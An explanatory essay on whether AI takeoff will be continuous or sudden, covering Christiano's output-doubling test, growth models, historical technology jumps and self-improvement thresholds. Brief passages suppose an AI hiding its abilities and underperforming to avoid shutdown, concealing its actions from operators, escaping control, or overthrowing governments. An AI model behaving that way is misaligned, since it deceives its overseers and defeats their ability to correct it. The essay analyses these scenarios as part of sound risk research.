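# Continuous versus discontinuous AI takeoff: Paul Christiano's case against a sudden self-improvement explosion

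## What continuous and discontinuous takeoff mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Some researchers expect AI to change the world only modestly until one system becomes able to improve itself and pulls far ahead of everyone else within hours, weeks or months. Others expect weaker AI to have greatly sped up research and the economy by then, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast. The best-known statement of the second view is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

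In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, with AI improving AI and each improvement helping to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does everything, and whether the process fizzles out or explodes. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long online debate about whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They later collected the debate as a book.

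Yudkowsky thought a discontinuous takeoff, also called a "fast" or "hard" takeoff, could happen. In this scenario, a single project builds the first sufficiently general AI, the AI redesigns itself, and nothing earlier has had comparable effects. Christiano's essay responds to this scenario.

### Christiano's position

Christiano accepts most of Good's argument. He expects AI to speed up the development of better AI, leading to runaway growth, but he disagrees with the usual account of the world just before that happens. On the hard-takeoff account, he wrote, economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. Christiano instead expects a continuous takeoff, in which growth does pass through 30% because AI somewhat weaker than the decisive system already has most of that system's effect. He called this "slow takeoff", which misleads many readers, because he meant that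 "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

In a commentary on the essay, published with a conversation between him and Christiano, Yudkowsky asked what "sooner" is measured against (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano's phrase holds if one fixes the date of superintelligence and looks at the years before it. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large effects may also come later, counting from today. Both comparisons are correct. Christiano's claim concerns the order of events and leaves the date of superintelligence open.

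He is not certain of this view, either. Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was also a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. This second forecast is about dates and is compatible with a continuous takeoff.

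### The output-doubling test

To make the claim checkable, Christiano stated it in terms of world output, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year. He predicted that output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise it will double over eight years before it first doubles over two. A doubling in *n* years corresponds to average annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1:

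| Time for output to double | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace, by Alexander's figure) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" means that the slower doubling has to finish before the faster one starts. If output stood still for three years and doubled in the fourth, the prediction would fail, even though output had doubled over the four years.

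Failures of this kind are rare in the historical record. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological change, looked for them in estimates of world output over the last twelve thousand years. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two doublings that were not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier span of 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Data that old are sparse, so this is weak evidence about anything except the last few thousand years.

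### Three questions about speed

Discussions of takeoff speed often merge three questions: whether progress breaks from its earlier trend, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time passes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs only by how long they take. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano guessed that years would pass between AI that raises growth to about 50% a year and AI that raises it to 100%, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

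A simple model helps to separate the questions. In it, output *Y* grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*^*r*, a form that economists often use for growth with feedback and that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines for AI. When *r* = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a finite date, although any real process would hit a limit first. When *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year and six months. The ninth doubling after the four-year one takes less than three days, and the whole series fits into eight years.

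That curve has no breaks and passes Christiano's test, but its last doublings are as abrupt as almost anything in a hard takeoff. A government that began to pay attention only at the start of the one-year doubling would have two years left.

With stronger feedback, the same kind of curve fails Christiano's test. Above *r* = 3, each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, so the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. The curve is still smooth. The test therefore measures how sharply growth accelerates, with a factor of four as the dividing line, and not whether growth is continuous in the mathematical sense.

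Yudkowsky, by contrast, mainly expected in 2021 that growth would stay around 5% a year until everyone died within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth. If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of output, this takeoff is discontinuous under the test. If only human production counts, the one-year doubling never comes and the test gives no answer. The AI's abilities may have climbed steadily even though output breaks from its trend as sharply as possible. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It produces a paper in a third-tier journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't specify how long ordinary growth would last before then, which could be five years or fifty.

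Calling a takeoff continuous requires specifying which quantity changes continuously. For Christiano, it is AI's effect on the world, with economic output as a proxy.

### Whether output is the right yardstick

The GDP proxy has drawn more criticism than the claim it stands for. One objection is that regulation and slow adoption can keep AI's power out of the economic statistics. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that designing a vaccine already took only about a day and that approval and deployment took up the rest of the time, so AI that cut the design work to an hour would change little. Self-driving cars also need permission to use the roads, but an AI that can build its own technology without asking anyone faces no such delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes the same objection using housing and medicine, and suggests a separate term for a world with very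 strong AI tools that are not making everybody rich. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected humans to shut it down on learning of them, and underperform until it no longer needed to.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. At 5%, output takes about fourteen years to double. If they are right, AI could far surpass human ability without producing either of the doublings that Christiano's test compares. One reason is that when AI makes half of what people buy vastly cheaper and the other half only slightly cheaper, the second half limits total output, so it hardly matters whether the first half became ten times cheaper or ten thousand.

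*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raised a problem I consider more serious if one cares about catastrophe.

For AI risk, the key date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Advances in AI lead to both faster economic growth and the point of no return after some delay, but the advances responsible may be different, and so may the delays. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to design products, build factories and undercut human wages in many jobs. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could do little of that, but it might be enough to steer a political faction. Governments in an arms race might also keep their best AI off the market. Kokotajlo cites European empires as a precedent, since they controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, but growth in world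 output only picked up strongly around 1850.

A takeoff can also count as slow by Christiano's test even if the decisive event comes before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo describes a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, escapes control early, and then transforms the economy so gradually that output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo calls these arguments inconclusive, and reports that Christiano, after discussing them, still expected growth to accelerate before such an event. He reasoned that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, leaving months to years to deploy one generation before a substantially better one exists.

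There is still a good case for tracking output. Christiano chose it as an indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage, and anyone can check it. Kokotajlo instead proposes five conditions to consider in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether the AI systems in use are diverse, whether people are alarmed, whether many projects share the lead, and whether the world has already become strange. These are closer to what people care about, but Kokotajlo concedes that they lack precise criteria. When Yudkowsky dismissed smooth trend lines as irrelevant, Christiano invited him to propose any other measurable effect and offered to make predictions about that instead. If AI caused output to double in four years, that would be strong evidence that AI short of superintelligence has large effects. If no such doubling occurred, the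 result would be harder to interpret, because AI might be weak or might simply not have been deployed.

### Yardsticks from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals mostly measure AI capability or AI research directly. Tom Davidson's earlier *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures how long AI takes to go from readily automating a fifth of cognitive work to readily automating all of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time from an "Automated Coder", which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. A superintelligence must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. One of the project's forecasters gave a 30% chance that this transition takes under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three.

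In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) looks instead at physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields by 2028. The question is then how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring. On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for months while physical technology barely changes, and then delivers centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical supply chain behind it, so the change takes years and is visible along the way. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly.

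These measures avoid the problem of slow adoption, but they don't address Christiano's question. Ten months between the Automated Coder and superintelligence would be a short time, but progress could still have accelerated without a break. The proposals in *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) are more relevant to his argument, because they would show how much AI research AI was already doing before it could do all of it. They include tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and how companies allocate computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric is reliable. Companies hold much of the information, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting.

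### What turns on the answer

One practical difference is how much warning people get. In a continuous takeoff, as Alexander describes it, people can see AI transforming the world before the situation becomes desperate, and governments have some chance to prepare. In a discontinuous takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Even in a continuous takeoff, though, a trend like the *r* = 2 curve above can give clear warning and still leave very little time to act.

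Whether one project can gain a decisive lead depends on how fast progress is as well as on whether it is continuous. If rivals' systems are almost as good and almost as useful, ordinary competition among companies and states shapes the outcome. But Cotra points out that if progress is fast enough, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, even without a break in the trend. Theft could erase such a lead. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during the explosion.

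Whether takeoff is continuous most directly affects safety research. If dangerous systems closely resemble the ones just before them, researchers can test their methods on the earlier systems and correct mistakes. Larger jumps between models would remove that opportunity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, and methods would have to work the first time. Christiano also hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the explosion. This requires a period when AI is good enough to help and people can still rely on it, which is more likely in a continuous takeoff. A continuous takeoff also makes long-range planning harder. Alexander quotes the commenter Raemon's point that plans that assume today's strategic landscape may be obsolete before anyone can carry them out.

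## Do weaker versions come first, and do they matter?

Christiano's general argument has two premises. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would also transform the world, and would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. If both premises hold, takeoff is continuous.

The argument relies on incentives as well as engineering. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Developers therefore have a reason to build each weaker version as soon as it is profitable.

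In his commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but thinks it proves little. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, the pile was almost critical but nearly useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. A precursor with 95% of the ingredients can have almost none of the impact, because the ingredients have to produce an ability and the ability then has to produce an effect, and either step can be abrupt.

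Yudkowsky and Christiano record Christiano's answer that he had no strong view about precursors "containing 90% of the technology". He expects earlier systems that can do practically the same things. On this reading, an almost-critical pile has nearly the same design as a reactor but performs far worse, so it doesn't count as a slightly worse reactor. This makes the first premise harder to accept, because someone has to reach nearly the same performance months or years earlier, but it makes the second easier to accept. Steam engines developed this way. The first ones wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water, and engineers took about a century to get from there to locomotives.

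One of Yudkowsky's examples is a problem even on this reading. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait. Alarming behavior starts only with a slightly more capable AI that can hide everything it does.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most important example comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech", but they have had far less than 10% of the impact. If AI followed the same pattern, a modest improvement to a system of little use could produce one that outclasses humanity.

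Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A trait under steady selection tends to improve gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. Natural selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily and considers chimpanzees a poor guide to the value of an AI just below human level.

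Yudkowsky argued that human evolution still shows what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an ape adapted to an ape's life. The resulting brain could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, but it was also general enough to build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small design changes open up many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming at. He also complained that Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently without showing how its abilities would grow with investment. But he granted that gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks, leads somewhat more towards broad, shallow abilities that might be useful early.

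Part of the dispute is about what changed in the brain as humans evolved. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that hominids had acquired better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue more useful and therefore worth growing. He said that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been a smaller burden relative to their bodies. Christiano thought that brain size or neuron count explained most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever, and that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would be less dangerous if humans were simply the result of more of the same kind of brain, with predictable returns. Cotra asked him for a calculation of how long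 evolution should have taken if size were the main factor, but he didn't have one.

That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thousand years ago humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth, so an investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs until very late. Companies might similarly invest in specialised robots and neglect the research that leads to general AI, because early general AI makes a poor robot. Christiano replied that general AI should be compared with the engineers who design the robots. A mediocre general AI could be extremely valuable as a research assistant, whereas early humans couldn't help natural selection design better animals. This is a good reason to expect early investment in general AI, provided that mediocre general AI exists for long enough to be put to work.

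In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution may simply have missed an opportunity. But culture may also be of little use until an animal is already clever. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average, which is 10 when *p* is 90% and 20 when *p* is 95%. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful. AI might make a similar jump even if its developers had aimed at usefulness from the start.

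Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that wider abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Those abilities would be by-products, as science was of human evolution. A commenter objected that Christiano's reply doesn't require developers to be better optimisers than evolution, as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness. Ngo also noted, in Christiano's favour, that people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to manage on its own.

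Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That small shift seems about right, because human evolution shows that a small change can have a vast effect, but it is a single case in which nothing was optimizing for that effect.

### How often past technologies jumped

Technology is a closer comparison, because people usually build it to be useful. Katja Grace and her colleagues studied how often it advances in sudden jumps, both to get a baseline for AI and to help settle a disagreement among researchers. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers collected candidate cases from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, some of which came in response to a bounty. They then looked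 for measures with usable historical data.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years and large if it was at least 100. They called it robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

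Ten events produced large robust discontinuities, and five produced moderate robust ones. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too unclear to support firm conclusions about them. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, these discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest discontinuities. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They used a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass to work, and the United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars. They were so expensive that AI Impacts found no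 clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. Yudkowsky remarked that the right choice of graph could make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual. Christiano replied that the bomb was more extreme than almost any other technology, but still far less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He said it took a few more years and tens of billions of dollars before the bomb significantly improved destruction or deterrence per dollar.

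The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. For military cargo, the jump in speed equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. People could have predicted it by following the progress of aircraft, but not from the Atlantic record alone. An AI ability might likewise improve for years without much effect until some other ability reached the necessary level.

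Discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply at least once, 14 had such a change at the same time as a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

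The type of measure also made a difference:

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| A product's main performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include the less certain jumps. The pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on measures close to what people want, but six performance trends are too few to establish it.

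The study has other limits. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Results also depend on the curve fitted to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve. A ten-year threshold would also miss an AI jump worth five years of recent progress, which would be enormous. The study found no ten-year jump in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 or in image recognition, but the image data covered only a couple of years.

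Grace's group had addressed AI directly in 2018, before completing the study. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's, was more likely than other technologies to bring a large discontinuity. The group considered such discontinuities extremely rare in other technologies, but still regarded the question about AGI as open. It had then verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The later study found 20 robust ones, so the base rate now looks less negligible than it did in 2018.

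Yudkowsky first responded to this kind of historical evidence by questioning how people choose it. In 2021 he said that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries and measures that have them. Christiano replied that nobody had handpicked the gradual cases, and asked for examples of jumps other than nuclear weapons. The study supports Christiano on this point, because it was a search for jumps. But Yudkowsky also expects AGI to be unlike earlier technologies, and if he is right, their record provides little evidence about AGI.

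### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Christiano accepts that jumps happen, but he thinks they tend to become gradually less likely as more people compete for larger rewards. When many people are making steady progress on a problem, he is surprised if someone suddenly leaps ahead, and problems worth a lot of money usually attract many people.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason for it. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would rise much less, because the better guns would cost far more. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern.

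AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a harder case for Christiano. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. According to Christiano, AlphaGo beat the best humans only slightly earlier than this trend predicted. But DeepMind kept improving its approach, and a successor, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and possible flaws in the ratings, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend, twice what he had first conceded. By AI Impacts' standard, that is on the border of a moderate discontinuity.

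Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to how little money had gone into computer Go before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over a problem previously left to individual programmers and small teams. He expects no such opening near AGI, when companies will already be investing vast sums. This is reasonable, but it makes AlphaGo weak evidence for either side. His view allows large jumps in neglected fields, so it is consistent with this one but did not predict it.

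EfficientZero, a system published in 2021, was a less clear test of Christiano's view than it first seemed. It learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind's earlier MuZero had needed 20 billion, or 200 million in a version that reused past frames. Yudkowsky suggested that this refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But MuZero had apparently reached a higher level of play with all those frames. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the 200-million-frame version would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was close to the trend. DeepMind also published similar results soon afterwards.

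Yudkowsky then agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and did not challenge Christiano's view, and he conceded him a point. He added that even a world with sudden jumps looks smooth most of the time, so one uneventful result is weak evidence. The estimate was uncertain because it came from extending a graph, and EfficientZero's first author said the team had not systematically measured how performance changed with more frames. Few people had been working on this benchmark, so a much larger gain would have been easier for Christiano to explain than the same gain in a crowded field.

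Yudkowsky's broader reply was that decisive work often happens outside the areas where most people in a field are working. Many people were working on transport when the Wright brothers built the Flyer, and military research was vast when physicists built the first atomic pile. Companies were spending billions on better software while a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo. So even if trillions of dollars go into AI, the decisive system could come from a prototype built outside the mainstream. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's condition assumes everyone can already see which path leads to AGI and how much it will pay.

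A commenter on the November exchange raised the related problem that the prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. Few people worked on powered aeroplanes in the Wrights' day, but many worked on balloons and airships, so flight as a whole was not neglected. After any jump, a defender of Christiano's view could say that the relevant field had been small.

Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. If the stakes are high, it attracts serious investment before it overtakes the old one, as he thinks solar power, digital computers and deep learning did. Observers can then track the progress of both and estimate when the new one will pull ahead. He said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would count against his view. He predicted that anything close to transformative AI would have more work behind it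 than language models had in 2021.

This reply works best for technologies that have to become products before they matter. The commenter pointed out that much of the work on ordinary software goes into user interfaces and compatibility with other programs. A dangerous AI might need neither, in which case people would have much less time to notice a new approach before it overtook the old one.

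## Does self-improvement arrive gradually or at a threshold?

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Mediocre AI speeds up research a little, and researchers use it to build better AI, which speeds up research more. By the time AI can make rapid progress alone, it will already have made slower progress alongside people. He concludes that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are.

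In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, if an AI that took a year to do so would already match them. He thinks cultural evolution likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that had happened, and doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, which falls as methods improve, or how much results improve while spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but perhaps irrelevant.

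The argument also gives a way to forecast takeoff. Forecasters can identify the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do, and estimate how long AI will then take to become twice as useful. Christiano expected this doubling to take about a year rather than weeks.

### A series of shorter doublings

In one of Christiano's examples, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. It doubles the speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling took 12 months and the pattern continues, all the doublings together take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months. After *t* months, research runs at 24/(24 − *t*) times its original speed, which is twice the original speed at 12 months, four times at 18, eight times at 21 and 24 times at 23. As on the earlier *r* = 2 curve for output, the speed never jumps, but most of the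 increase comes in the last few weeks.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that Solomonoff used the same arithmetic in 1985. If AI did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would halve the wait for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would take four.

Both examples assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research, so researchers working twice as fast finish it in half the time. Whether an explosion happens, and how fast, depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each doubling took one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals would be 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and the whole series would take four years. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take 12 months and there would be no explosion.

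### The chain-reaction objection

Yudkowsky replied that simple models of self-improvement contain a threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and a reactor at *k* = 0.999 behaves very differently from one at *k* = 1.001. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each AI-made improvement leads to without human help. (This *k* is unrelated to the constant in the earlier growth equation.) Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but thought the gap might be only a month or an hour.

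If each improvement leads to *k* more, the chain of improvements dies out when *k* is below the threshold of 1. The total, counting the original, is then 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. Above the threshold, the chain grows without limit, but the growth can be slow. The number of new improvements per generation takes about 693 generations to double at *k* = 1.001, and about as long to halve at *k* = 0.999. After ten generations, the numbers of new improvements in these two chains differ by only about 2%.

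How sudden this looks depends on how long each generation takes. At one second each, 693 generations take less than 12 minutes. At one day each, they take almost two years, and at one month each, about 58 years.

The answer also depends on how fast *k* rises. As long as people keep supplying improvements, AI eventually multiplies their output by 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.5, the crossover point, output doubles and half of all improvements come from AI. At *k* = 0.9, output is ten times what people would produce alone. If *k* climbs from 0.5 to 1 over several years, research speeds up enormously before AI reaches the threshold. But if a single discovery takes *k* from 0.3 to 1.5, research goes from 1.4 times human speed straight to runaway growth. If each generation of improvements took one day, the number of new improvements would then double in less than two days.

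The analogy therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if generations are short or *k* rises quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that one cycle of the feedback loop takes decades for a new generation of chipmaking equipment, months for better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and seconds for changes to the software around a model. It predicts that the fastest loops will run out of gains soon, because they improve only a small part of the system. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* adds that *k* may exceed 1 only for a while, because early AI is too weak to help much and later improvements become too hard to find.

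### A simple model of the crossover

A commenter on a later exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky proposed an equation that contains both gradual change and a shift from one kind of growth to another:

d*A*/d*t* = *h* + *cA*

Here *A* is the quality of AI, *h* is the rate at which people improve it, and *c* is the strength of the feedback from AI to its own improvement. While *A* is small, people do almost all the work and progress is linear. Later the *cA* term dominates and growth is exponential. At the crossover, *cA* equals *h*, so progress runs at 2*h*, twice the human rate.

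If *A* starts at zero and *c* stays constant, the rate of progress doubles at regular intervals. If the crossover comes after ten years, the rate is four times the human rate after twenty years and eight times after thirty. This is about as gradual as a takeoff could be. An abrupt takeoff requires a sudden rise in *c*. If *c* became a hundred times larger at the crossover, the rate of progress would jump from 2*h* to 101*h* and then double about every five weeks.

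Yudkowsky did describe ways that might happen. Someone might assemble all the pieces of general intelligence and find that they work. Unlike evolution, the developers could then immediately use a hundred times as many chips to build a version a hundred times larger, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster. That could be more brainpower than people had put into designing it. Another commenter compared his view to a locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at 1 km/h, but once they fit the part, it accelerates under its own power to 100 km/h without ever cruising at 20 km/h.

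Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and that his claim about the crossover holds in it, but he found its treatment of technology somewhat implausible. In the equation, people working alone add the same amount every year. In reality, their improvements compound. He estimated that AI efficiency would double roughly every year with human work alone, and he expected it to double about every six months once AI did most of the work, then faster and faster. Growth would change from exponential to hyperbolic, as in the earlier growth model when *r* is above 1.

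A simple equation with this behavior is d*A*/d*t* = *gA* + *cA*², where *g* is the growth rate that people achieve alone. If human work alone doubles *A* every 12 months, the last four doublings before the crossover take about 11, 10, 9 and 7 months. The next three take about 5, 3 and 2 months, and all the doublings after the crossover fit into one year. Growth accelerates smoothly through the crossover, although the year after it would be extraordinary.

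Models like this don't guarantee a continuous takeoff. Christiano said in 2022 that, given growth models and current trends, there was a reasonable chance that takeoff would fail his own output-doubling test. He thought the same evidence made it very unlikely that takeoff would last only weeks or that a small team would bring it about.

### Ordinary research or a lone breakthrough

He made that remark in a long reply to Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano contrasted his own expectations with those he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky:

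| | Christiano's view | The view he attributed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Who does AI research before takeoff | People and AI share the work, and AI does more and more of it | Mostly people |
| When AI becomes good at AI research | Around the time it becomes good at other work | When it can improve enough of its own design to keep going alone |
| What happens at *k* = 1 | Little, because AI passes it well before takeoff | A single innovation may carry AI past it and start the takeoff |
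| How long the acceleration takes | Years | Very little time compared with human-led research |
| Who gets the improvements | Many companies, as with research today | The system or laboratory that made them |
| The rest of the world just before takeoff | AI is already doing remarkable things in many fields | Much like today |

Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before surpassing them at AI research, though he called these numbers made up. He expected that even within research, people would add value in some places after AI had taken over others. He also criticised Yudkowsky's older idea that humans are unusually bad at programming because they lack a "codic cortex", a brain region for code like the one for vision. If so, an AI that had one might leap far ahead of people at rewriting itself. Christiano pointed out that the AI systems that actually write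 code had learned to do it with human tools and in human styles.

Soares answered that he didn't hold the view in the right-hand column. He expected AI to cross some important threshold, which could be the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, the one for self-improvement, or one nobody had foreseen. Self-improvement would make the effects larger. But he thought it would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network, so self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had earlier confused the self-improvement threshold with others, and apologised.

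Another participant gave reasons to expect several thresholds at once. Scientific understanding often comes suddenly, when many ideas begin to make sense together, and if human evolution is a guide, an AI that can do one science might soon be able to do them all.

Soares's answer limits what the crossover argument can prove. The argument still gives a good reason to doubt that self-improvement will start a sudden takeoff, since AI that improves AI slowly should come before AI that does it quickly. But it doesn't rule out a sudden gain in general ability that makes AI much better at research and everything else at once.

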